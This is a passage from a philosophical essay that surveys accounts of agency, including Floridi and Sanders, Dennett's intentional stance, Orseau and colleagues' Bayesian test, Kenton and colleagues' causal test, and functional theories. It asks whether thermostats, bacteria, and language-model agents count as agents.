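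They accepted that a thermostat and a bacterium both meet the definition, and said that extreme cases sometimes give strange results. The river probably does not meet it, because it has nothing we could call an agenda or a sense. Whether something is an agent can also depend on where it is, since a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

These conditions sensibly separate language models from language-model agents. A model that receives one question and produces one answer is much like the payroll program, although each word it produces affects the next. In a language-model agent, a change to a file affects the next test result, which affects the next change. The definition also allows one agent to contain others. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a computer's files, as both a single agent and a group of four. The four wander through the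 system, compress files, make back-up copies and put Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. So the question of whether the agent is the language model, the loop or a collection of loops may have several correct answers.

The phrase "its own agenda" is the least clear part of the definition. Franklin and Graesser apply it both to evolved drives and to goals set by a designer. If it means a set of desires, the definition attributes mental states after all. It could instead mean only that the system's activity tends towards certain results, but then the thermostat has an agenda and the word "own" adds little.

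### Floridi and Sanders

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to make such definitions precise by stating the level of abstraction at which a system is described. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are features that can take different values, together with an account of what each one stands for. In one of their examples, a taster may record a wine's colour and smell, while a buyer records its vintage, supplier and price. Both describe the same bottle correctly, but some questions can be answered at only one of the two levels.

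Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, distinguish these levels of abstraction from levels of organisation, which are layers of the thing itself, as cells and organs are layers of an animal. They apply the same method to the Turing test and to observation in quantum physics.

At a given level, an agent has to meet three conditions. We can express them with a rule f that takes the system's present state s and an input i and gives its next state:

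next s = f(s, i)

The system is interactive if inputs can change its state s. It is autonomous if s can also change without any input. It is adaptable if the transition rule f can change, so that the same input in the same state would later have a different result. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, but if we observe only the temperature and the switch, it isn't autonomous, because it changes state only when the temperature changes. Floridi and Sanders's definition is therefore stricter than Franklin and Graesser's.

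Whether a machine is adaptable depends on the level at which it is described. One of the paper's examples is a program that learns. To a user who sees only its responses, its rule appears to change with experience, so it counts as an agent. To someone who can read the code, it is following a fixed procedure, so it does not adapt. If our game-playing program loses to a certain opening on Monday and beats it on Friday, the player sees a new rule. The programmer, who includes the program's adjustable numbers in the state s, sees that the procedure for updating them has not changed.

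Any system can be described as following a fixed rule if we count everything that changes as part of its state. This is true of people too. Someone who recorded the condition of every cell in a brain might find that only the state changed, while the laws of physics stayed fixed. It would therefore be unfair to describe machines at the level of their code and people at the level of their conversation, and then conclude that only people adapt.

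Floridi and Sanders used these conditions to argue for what they call "mind-less morality". They count any agent that can do moral good or evil as a moral agent, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. They represent morality by a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. This is easiest to apply when the observables are numbers. For a program that controls a patient's medication, for example, one threshold might be the highest safe dose. People have to choose the threshold, but it need not be encoded in the program.

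They also separated accountability from responsibility. Holding an agent accountable, in their sense, means identifying it as the source of a good or bad action, while holding it responsible means judging that it deserves praise or blame. A rescue dog that finds a missing child is the source of something good, although we do not suppose that it has reflected on its duties. When software does harm, people can modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it, whether or not it feels guilt.

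### Is the definition too wide?

Critics have attacked both the conditions and how Floridi and Sanders use them. Floridi and Sanders expected the objection that machines have no intentions, and replied that intentions would be a useful addition but are not necessary, since we do not have access to an agent's mental states when we observe what it does. To the objection that machines have no goals, they replied that we can choose a level at which goal-directed behaviour is observable and require it there.

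That second reply may be more important than they thought, because a river can meet their three conditions at a level that includes water height, rainfall and the shape of the valley. It is interactive because it rises after rain. It is autonomous because its banks can collapse on a dry day, after months of slow wear. It is adaptable because a flood can cut a new channel, so that the next storm of the same size has a different effect. The river fails if we also require it to correct departures from a goal, but then the definition relies for much of its force on the older idea of feedback.

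*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also criticises the three conditions, and describes the moral agents in this theory as essentially systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction. One objection is that nothing is really an agent if a change of viewpoint can remove its agency. The defence is that the choice of level is not arbitrary. It depends on what we want to explain, and once we have chosen, the observables either have the required pattern or do not. Similarly, whether a road counts as smooth depends on the scale at which we examine it, but at any given scale the answer depends on the road's surface and not on our wishes.

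However, designers and users may have different interests. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* describes systems controlled by tables, only some of which the system can modify. It argues that a system with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent when viewed at the designer's level, and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. This is a good reason not to let a company use its customers' ignorance of the code to escape blame. It is less clear that it counts against the system's agency, since a designer could be fully responsible for releasing something that acts.

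Himma treats accountability and moral responsibility as the same thing, so for him one without the other makes no sense. The disagreement is partly about words. Everyone can agree that tracing harm to a particular program and correcting it is useful, and that doing so does not show the program deserves punishment. But engineers also trace floods to a weak dam and repair it. Floridi and Sanders need their conditions for agency to separate the program from the dam, so the dispute about responsibility leads back to whether those conditions are good enough.

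### Agency without intelligence

In 2023, Floridi applied this way of thinking to ChatGPT and other language models. He argued that they can successfully perform, without intelligence, tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, and that this separation of performance from intelligence is new. In 2025 he extended the claim, arguing that human agency is only one of the many forms agency can take, and that AI is better understood as a new kind of agency than as an artificial version of biological intelligence.

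Many people would say that a bacterium acts, though it does not reason about chemistry, so agency doesn't generally require much intelligence. Floridi's claim that language models have no intelligence is separate, and it depends on what the word means. If "intelligence" means the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a language-model agent that repairs unfamiliar software has some. If it implies understanding or experience, the claim raises the same disputes about minds that his conditions for agency were meant to avoid. His claim that these systems act could be true whether or not they are intelligent.

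Van Lier objects that such systems act only together with people. People build them, give them tasks and use the results, so perhaps the agent is the whole arrangement of person and machine. This objection is persuasive for a chatbot that does nothing until somebody writes to it. It is less persuasive for a language-model agent that works overnight, chooses a different repair when the first one fails and changes files nobody asked it to touch, because the person who started it did not contribute to those steps.

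The objection resembles Johnson's point about designers and users, and the same reply applies. The fact that other people contribute does not show that the machine contributes nothing. A surgeon can't operate without a hospital, but we still distinguish what the surgeon does from what the nurses do.

### What infants expect of a circle

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found evidence that people can recognise goals before they think about minds. In an experiment published in 1995, twelve-month-old infants watched an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. The researchers repeated the film until the infants lost interest, and then removed the barrier. In one new film the small circle made the same jump with nothing in its way, and in another it went straight to the large circle.

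Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. If these infants had only been tracking movements, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which was new. Instead, they looked longer at the familiar jump. A second group had first seen films in which the barrier was not in the way, so the jump was never necessary. These infants did not show the same preference. The natural interpretation is that the first group expected the circle to reach its goal by the most direct path available.

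In 1999, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues reported the same expectation in nine-month-old infants, but not in six-month-olds. The nine-month-olds had this expectation even when the film gave no sign that the circle moved under its own power.

The 1995 paper described the infants as taking the intentional stance, Dennett's name for treating a system as a rational believer. Gergely and Csibra later preferred a more modest description, the teleological stance. On this account, the infant expects an action to be an efficient way to reach a goal in the physical situation. The infant can take the barrier into account without supposing that the circle has noticed it.

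The two stances give different predictions when a belief is false. If someone removes the barrier while the circle is "looking" the other way, an observer who considers only the real situation will expect a straight path, while one who considers the circle's beliefs will expect a jump. Similarly, if someone deletes a file that a language-model agent's record still lists, the agent will probably try to open it. To predict this, we need to know what the record contains, but we don't have to call the record a belief.

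The experiments make it plausible that the concept of a goal need not include the concept of a mental state, as a behavioural account of agency requires. But they do not show that infants never think about minds, and some psychologists give simpler or richer explanations of the same looking times.

Adults often attribute much more. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. Two saw the shapes as birds, and nearly everyone else saw them as people. Viewers commonly described the larger triangle as a bully and the other two shapes as a couple trying to escape from it.

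The shapes in the film felt no anger or fear, and they had no goals either. Heider and Simmel had decided each movement in advance. The circle shown to the infants was equally unresponsive, and would have gone through a barrier that suddenly appeared in its path. A torpedo, by contrast, would have responded if its target had changed course. Our impressions can therefore mislead us about goals as well as feelings, but we can check a claim about goals by changing the situation and seeing what the system does. It is much harder to find such a test for claims about character, such as whether a triangle is a bully.

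### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any hour-long test of conversation just by looking up its replies. Its makers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a person types the first remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought that this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the only intelligence involved was that of the people who wrote the list.

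We can adapt the example to a language-model agent by giving a machine a table that lists every possible combination of task and record of work so far, with a sensible next step beside each. If a test of its code fails, the machine looks up the record that now includes the failure and prints a request to change another line. Feedback connects the machine to its surroundings, and its output affects what it receives later, as Franklin and Graesser require. It seems to learn, because its response to a question depends on everything that came before, but at the designer's level the table never changes.

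This machine could not exist. If each of a hundred turns allowed only ten continuations, the table would need 10^100 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. So Descartes was right about machines that need a separate arrangement for every situation. Real language models avoid this problem by computing replies from a far smaller set of numbers instead of storing a reply to every conversation. The same numbers contribute to many replies.

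So good performance over a wide range of situations is strong evidence that something more than a lookup table is producing it, but that doesn't make intelligence the same thing as a pattern of behaviour. Block's argument against equating the two requires only that the machine be possible, since two systems could then respond identically even though only one of them was intelligent.

Block's example is less damaging to a behavioural definition of agency than to one of intelligence. Most people who call a thermostat or a bacterium an agent do not think it is clever, and they could likewise accept Block's machine as an agent without intelligence, much as Floridi describes real AI systems. Those who still feel that the machine does not act probably think action requires a certain kind of internal process. Davidson's climber gives them some support, since a hand that slips can look exactly like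 a hand that lets go. But we could tell these apart by what would have happened if the climber had intended something else. Block's machine is built to respond correctly to all such variations, so we would have to look inside it to find anything wrong.

We can state the behavioural conditions in terms of signals, errors and changes of state or rule, without mental words for either people or machines, so behavioural accounts can meet the strong requirement. But they don't separate all artificial agents from genuine ones. Torpedoes and thermostats have purposes on the feedback account, and programs that learn are agents on Floridi and Sanders's account if we don't look at the code. Such machines differ from other agents in their origin and in how much they can do, but on these accounts they really act. Anyone who thinks a thermostat is too simple to act has to add a condition that excludes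 it without also excluding the bacterium.

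## Is agency a fact about the system or a way of describing it?

Anyone who knows a thermostat's setting and the room's temperature can predict whether the heating will come on, without saying that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. But when a cat is stalking a pigeon, it is hard to say anything useful about the cat's next move without mentioning what it is after. Dennett thought this was the main difference between clear and doubtful cases of agents. In his view, something is an agent if we gain enough by treating it as one. This suggests that agency may be a way of describing a system rather than a fact about it.

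### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In 1971, Dennett considered how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. In principle, she could use the laws of physics to calculate what every current in the machine will do, which Dennett called the physical stance. If she has a copy of the program, she can take the design stance and work through its instructions, assuming the machine works as its makers intended. If she knows nothing about the circuits or the program, she can take the intentional stance. She supposes that the computer knows the position and wants to win, asks what a good player would do, and expects that move.

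Only the intentional stance is practical against a strong program, even for the people who wrote it. The same method works for people and animals. We assume the system is rational, then work out what it ought to believe given what it can detect and what it ought to want given its needs or task. We then predict it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true.

The higher stances make prediction easier, but they rely on extra assumptions. A prediction based on a machine's program fails if a wire has come loose, and a prediction that a bird will fly away from a cat fails if the bird is dead. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that even healthy people are often irrational, so assuming that they are rational should lead to bad predictions. For example, a gambler may bet on red because black has come up five times in a row. We can predict this bet only because we know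 that his mistake is common. But the bet makes sense given his false belief about roulette, so our prediction still relies mostly on the assumption that he is rational.

### Dennett's real patterns

If the intentional stance is only a tool for prediction, beliefs and desires might be convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended what he called a mild realism. He argued that the stance works only because behaviour contains patterns, and that these patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

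Dennett illustrated this with a program that prints rows of dots in alternating blocks, ten black and then ten white, and changes some of the dots at random. Listing 900 dots individually takes 900 yes-or-no answers. If the program changes only nine dots, it is much shorter to describe the blocks and list the positions of the nine exceptions, since each position takes about ten answers. If every dot has an even chance of changing, the blocks disappear and we can do no better than the full list. For him, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description.

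Patterns in behaviour can be real in the same way. Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so can predict exactly how his fingers will move when he telephones an order for 500 shares. But the stockbroker could have placed the same order with many other movements and words, and the market would have responded identically. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed something about the world, even though all their predictions were correct.

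Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. We can use a chair's centre of gravity to work out whether the chair will tip over, even though it is not one of the chair's atoms. The centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock Dennett ever lost is equally well defined but useless. Dennett was amused that philosophers criticised the comparison for opposite reasons, some because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictions and others because they thought them obviously real.

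A harder problem is that the same data can contain more than one pattern. Two observers might explain a person's behaviour with different sets of beliefs and desires, each dismissing different parts of it as noise, and predict it equally well. Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which of them is right. This is a serious problem if we want to know exactly what a machine believes, but it matters less if we only want to know whether the machine is an agent, because both observers would agree that it is.

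### Is human intentionality derived too?

Searle would say that a machine's states are about things only because people interpret them that way, however well we can predict the machine. Dennett agreed that a machine's intentionality is derived, but he thought that ours is too.

One of his examples was a vending machine, built in the United States, that enters a certain state whenever it accepts a quarter. Its owners move it to Panama, where people use it with quarter-balboa coins of the same size and weight. The state that used to signal a quarter now signals a quarter-balboa, and if someone puts in an American quarter, the machine makes an error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what its state is about depends on the job people have given it.

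Most people will accept this about vending machines but think their own thoughts are different. Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a capsule until then. To protect the capsule, the sleeper builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and revise its plans without further instructions. If machines have only derived intentionality, the robot's states must get their content from the sleeper's purposes. Dennett then pointed out that we can also describe human bodies as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve genes. If the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours should be derived too.

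Critics reply that natural selection has no purposes and genes don't mean anything, so there is nothing for our intentionality to derive from. This is a good objection to the claim that our intentionality is derived in the same sense as a vending machine's, but it also supports the more important part of Dennett's case. If states with content arose in us through a process that had no such states, a system's states can acquire content without inheriting it from anyone. Someone who thinks the robot is different has to explain why having a designer with purposes would prevent its states from acquiring content in the same way.

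### Does taking the stance attribute a mind?

Someone can predict a chess program's moves by asking what it wants without deciding whether it really wants anything. Dennett thought there was nothing more to decide, because he held that having beliefs just is being a system whose behaviour others can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance. If he is right, whenever the stance succeeds in predicting a machine, the machine has beliefs in the same sense as a person, and his account does not meet even the weak requirement.

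We can also use the intentional stance without concluding that a system really has beliefs, as Chalmers does when he speaks of quasi-beliefs. People usually hesitate to draw that conclusion because of cases like Block's lookup machine, or a robot twin that behaves exactly like some person. We would attribute all the person's beliefs to the twin, but many people think it might have none. Dennett denied that anything could behave so much like a person and lack a mind. Whoever is right, we would predict the twin's behavior equally well, so an account of agency could rely on the success of the predictions without settling whether the twin has a mind.

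Such an account would still describe agents in mental terms, which the strong requirement forbids. To meet it, the account would have to replace "believes" and "wants" with non-mental terms that lead to the same predictions.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a mathematical replacement. They imagined an observer who sees a system's inputs and outputs, one pair at each step, and already knows where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The observer compares two descriptions of this record. A device description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An agent description scores possible outcomes and assumes that the system chooses the output that leads to the highest total score, with some chance of a mistake at each step.

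The observer doesn't simply pick the best description of each kind after seeing the record. She gives every device rule a weight in advance and averages over them to find D, the probability of the record if the system is a device. She averages over the possible goals in the same way to find A, the probability of the record if the system is an agent. If she initially thought the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

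probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They made a triangle follow various paths and calculated how probable each path was under the two kinds of description. The device rules could depend only on the kind of square in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. That made 24 possible situations. Four possible moves in each allowed hundreds of trillions of exact rules, while there were only four goals, one for each balloon.

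The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description. If one description scores a point lower than another, the path is about 2.7 times as probable under that description.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
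| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path to the balloon is over 900 times more probable if the triangle is an agent. Even the long detour favours an agent, because this balloon was so hard to reach that a system without the goal would have been unlikely to get there. A short rule explains the path of the triangle that follows the walls much better than a goal of avoiding them, although the triangle might look as if it has that goal.

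In two of the results, the classification depends heavily on which descriptions are available. For the triangle that changed balloons, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent description that allows goals to change occasionally. Without this allowance, the agent score is 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's. The random path is classified as a device with a probability of 92%, but neither kind of description fits it well. An observer who simply gave the four moves equal chances would score 138.6, which is better than both. The method treats "device" and "agent" as the only possibilities, so it can classify a system as a device merely because the agent description fits even worse.

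Orseau and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". They also discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. A full account of how it works would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short description. It can therefore count as an agent although it only reacts. On the standard theory, by contrast, an agent must have beliefs and desires that combine to produce the move.

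The weights raise a further problem. In the general version of the method, a description's weight halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. But a device rule can contain a complete planning program together with a goal, so some device description can explain anything an agent description can, using a fixed number of extra bits to write down the planner. That number limits the odds in favour of an agent, however much evidence the observer collects. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device rules that take a long time to compute. Since agents would not be penalised for the time they spend planning, almost everything might then look like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer has to make them before seeing any evidence.

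### A system that moves towards a lamp

Suppose that a system can move only left or right, and that we watch it make ten moves. The lamp is on its right for five moves and on its left for the other five, and the system moves towards the lamp every time. If we describe it as an agent that seeks the lamp and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the probability of the record is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

If we describe it as a device that moves right 90% of the time, the probability is

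0.9^5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 0.000006

The record is about 59,000 times more probable under the first description than under the second. Someone who considered only these two descriptions and initially thought them equally likely should now be almost certain that the system is an agent.

However, we could also describe the system as a device that moves towards whichever side is lit, again with 90% reliability. This rule also gives the record a probability of 0.35, so the evidence doesn't favour either description, and the observer should keep her initial opinion. If she thinks the rule takes three more bits to state than the goal, the odds are eight to one that the system is an agent, and if she thinks the reverse, they are eight to one against. Another thousand such moves would make no difference, since the two descriptions give the same probability to each one.

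The observer could learn more by changing the situation. Suppose she bends the track into a ring and blocks the short way to the lamp. A device that moves to the lit side will keep pushing against the barrier, whereas an agent that seeks the lamp should turn and go the long way round. If the system goes round, we can extend the rule to cover barriers, and then the next obstacle, but the rule gets longer while the goal stays the same. This is a good reason to call something an agent if it reaches the same result in many different circumstances, and it makes the observer's initial opinion less important.

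### What if its actions had different effects?

Orseau and colleagues judge a system by what it does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this could classify things that produce good results by accident as agents. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would not adapt. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

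Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the chances for left and right swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should learn to go left. If the experimenter also changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, the mouse should go back to choosing right.

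A change in the rule is not enough to identify an agent. A metal gate swells in hot weather, so its movement changes with the climate, but it would change in the same way even if its movements had no effect on anything. Kenton and colleagues therefore also check what happens when an action loses its effects. If the floor carried the mouse to a random square regardless of what it did, moving the cheese should no longer change the mouse's behavior. A similar test separates means from ends. If the mouse got cheese equally often on either side, it would stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

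The experiment requires only that the mouse has had enough trials to adjust to the changes, although Kenton and colleagues say that it must be aware of them. They can therefore state the whole test in terms of what would happen under various interventions, without ascribing thoughts to the mouse.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. Suppose someone replaces its heater with an air conditioner. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, the room gets colder, and the air conditioner stays on. But if the designers had known about the air conditioner, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn from reward. A program in training can adapt to new effects, but once its designers have frozen it, it generally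 can't. On this view, our game-playing program is an agent only in combination with its training.

This seems to explain why many people think a thermostat's purpose belongs to its designers. But it may also exclude the bacterium. In the 1960s, the biologist Julius Adler found that bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can hardly use as food. If swimming towards a chemical stopped benefiting a bacterium, the bacterium might well keep doing it, and natural selection could take many generations to change this behaviour. If the thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, then by the same reasoning the bacterium may be an agent only together with its evolution.

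A language-model agent may do better than either. Kenton and colleagues remark that people are easy to test because we can just tell them how the consequences of their actions have changed, and we can do the same with a language-model agent. Suppose a developer adds a note that the command for running tests now erases the files it tests. The agent will probably stop requesting that command, even though the numbers in its network are still frozen. To check that the agent isn't just reacting to an alarming word, the developer could add that a backup immediately restores anything the command erases. If the agent then uses the command again, this is some evidence that its behavior depends on the consequences.

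Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents, but only under strong assumptions, such as that every agent always makes the best choice available to it. If a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure mistakenly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the procedure is theoretical and that researchers cannot apply it in practice.

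The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the cheese and records only where the mouse goes, being on the right will look like its goal. In another example, one part of a learning program estimates the reward for each move and another part chooses moves based on these estimates. A detailed model of the program contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes a more damaging objection. The procedure requires the modeller to treat some variables as the mechanisms behind others, such as the mouse's rule or the slipperiness of the ice, but Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

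### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this sort of relativity affects every part of agency. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, which they divide into having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal and adapting. They claim that deciding whether a system meets any one of these conditions requires an arbitrary choice. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

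The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the easiest case. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. We face a similar choice with a language-model agent and its tools. Abel and colleagues note that moving the boundary can change important properties, such as which policy is best. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the choice of variables can determine whether a model contains an agent. On adaptation, they largely agree with Floridi and Sanders that whether a system adapts depends on how we describe it.

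Their most important argument is that we can describe any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal, so we need some further principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of appearing to be a rock. A mathematical result supports this. If a system gives the same score to every outcome, all of its possible actions are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with this "goal".

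Abel and colleagues are right that we need such a principle, but this does not make the choice arbitrary. Suppose we describe the lamp-seeking system as an agent that doesn't care where it goes. All ten moves are consistent with this description, but each has a probability of only one half under it, so the whole record has a probability of about 0.001. The record is more than 350 times as probable if the system seeks the lamp. Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring descriptions that make the evidence probable is also a choice. But we make the same choice in every other investigation, and few people conclude from this that gravity exists only relative to a frame.

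They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible principle. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of reference frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

### Measuring how a system processes information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They also distrust definitions based on behaviour alone, because the best poker player may lose with bad cards, and systems that behave alike may work very differently inside. They therefore look for a property of the system's internal dynamics that every agent must have, although having it does not guarantee agency.

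They distinguish three classes of system. A Class I system has no memory and simply passes on its input, perhaps scaled up or down, with some noise. A Class II system can have an internal state that depends on past inputs, but it always transforms information in the same way. In a Class III system, the transformation changes as a result of the system's own activity. If I is the input, R the output and T the transformation, we can write this as

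R = T(I) + noise

next T = G(T, R)

where G is the rule by which the transformation changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents.

They illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat switch and two electronic components. A plot of the switch's output against its input gives two straight lines. The first component is a memristor, whose resistance depends on the electrical signals it has already received. The same input can therefore produce different outputs, so its plot forms a loop, which it keeps retracing. The second is a memristor with slow adjustments modelled on how sensory receptors adapt, and its loop gradually drifts.

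This looks like the kind of condition we need to exclude the thermostat but keep the bacterium. Bacteria adapt to a steady concentration of a chemical by becoming less sensitive to it, which lets them detect further changes. This plausibly puts them in Class III, while Kagan and colleagues put the simple thermostat in Class I.

However, their treatment of the thermostat is unconvincing. In their simulation, a timer turns the switch on and off regardless of the input, whereas in a real thermostat the temperature controls the switch. They say that, without noise, we could work out a Class I system's input from its output. But if I know only that my heating is on, I can't tell whether the room is at 10 degrees or 15. They also list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats under Class II, although both names usually refer to the same kind of device.

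A deeper problem is that the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as part of a system's state. Kagan and colleagues say that the plain memristor stays in Class II because the equations governing its state stay fixed. But the equations governing the adjustments in the other memristor are fixed too. If we count T as part of its state, a Class III system becomes a Class II system, just as Floridi and Sanders's adaptable systems stop being adaptable. The language-model agent can also be put in either class. Its network is frozen during a task, so it belongs to Class II if we treat the network as the transformation and the record as part of its state. It belongs to Class III if we instead treat the record as part of what determines how it transforms new inputs. Kagan and colleagues therefore face a version of the relativity they wanted to avoid.

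### Can agency be relative and still real?

A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both speeds are matters of fact. A property can likewise be relative to a level of abstraction and still be objective, so Kagan and colleagues are wrong to suggest otherwise.

The comparison with motion is limited in an important way, because we have no method for converting a verdict about agency in one frame into a verdict in another, and Abel and colleagues do not offer one. With motion, someone who knows the passenger's speed relative to the train, and the train's speed relative to the track, can calculate the passenger's speed relative to the track. Until someone finds a similar method for agency, two people who use different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree about the system or are only answering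 different questions.

People can often avoid this problem by describing what the system does in more detail. "The thermostat is an agent" is unclear, but "the thermostat corrects changes in temperature and does not adapt when the heater starts to cool" is true in any frame that includes those events. Dennett's patterns are similar. Our interests determine which pattern we notice, but not whether a description is shorter than the full list of data and predicts what will happen next.

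The accounts also differ in how much they leave to the observer. Two people using Orseau and colleagues' method can reach different answers from the same evidence because they started with different opinions about which descriptions were likely. Kenton and colleagues' causal test should give both people the same answer, whatever they expected, if they choose the same variables and satisfy the other assumptions. Agency as the causal test defines it is therefore the better candidate for a fact about the system.

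### Made and unmade agents

None of these tests separates artificial agents as such from genuine ones. Orseau and colleagues deliberately leave out the design stance, so who or what built a system makes no difference unless it affects the system's inputs and outputs. An animal and a robot that followed the same path to the same balloon, with the same information, would get the same test result. Kagan and colleagues likewise apply the same vocabulary to brains, cultured nerve cells and electronic circuits when they process information in the same way.

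Kenton and colleagues sometimes take a system's origin into account, but they apply the same reasoning to machines and organisms. A designer can supply the adaptability that a thermostat lacks, and natural selection can do the same for a simple organism. In both cases, the agent is the larger system that includes the designer or natural selection. A machine that adapts to new consequences of its actions without its designers' help counts as an agent by itself.

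On Dennett's account, if treating a machine as rational predicts its behavior as well as it does an animal's, then the machine is as much an agent as the animal. Someone who still denies that the machine is a genuine agent can't base that on how it behaves or would behave in other circumstances. She might appeal instead to its history, because two systems that now work in the same way may have very different origins.

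## Does a history of learning give a machine goals of its own?

A heart that stops pumping blood has failed, but a stone that does not pump blood has not failed at anything. Many philosophers of biology explain this difference by history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helped animals leave more offspring with similar hearts. Pumping therefore helps explain why hearts exist, which makes it the heart's proper function, meaning what a part or state is supposed to do because of its history of selection or learning. The sound is not part of that function, so a heart that pumps silently is still working properly.

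A heart keeps its function even when it can no longer perform it, and people's opinions don't change what that function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that use such functions to explain what mental states are about. A machine's history of learning might similarly explain how it could have goals.

### Functions and goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that agents are subject to a standard of success. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but it does not do so well or badly. A heart does have a standard to meet, but we don't usually consider it an agent. Butlin concludes that an agent needs functions, which can belong to a part of a system, and also a goal, which belongs to the whole system.

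Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a hose keeps leaking gas because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea excludes such cases by listing the processes that create functions, which include natural selection and learning from feedback. Butlin follows him, partly because these two processes, unlike whatever keeps the hose leaking, build up complex abilities that produce the same result in varied circumstances.

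Learning works much like selection, except that it changes a single system rather than a population. In both, features such as inherited traits or a network's adjustable numbers produce outputs that affect the surroundings, and feedback determines which features last. Dennett (1974) pointed out the same likeness in the psychologists' Law of Effect, according to which animals come to repeat rewarded responses, so that the responses in effect compete as organisms do.

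### Dretske's bird

Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour that thought controls, and that only learning can give thought this control. In Butlin's summary, an output of type B is an action if a certain kind of internal state, R, causes it and three conditions hold:

1. States of type R correlate with some feature of the environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in a state of type R.
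3. It learns this partly because states of type R correlate with E.

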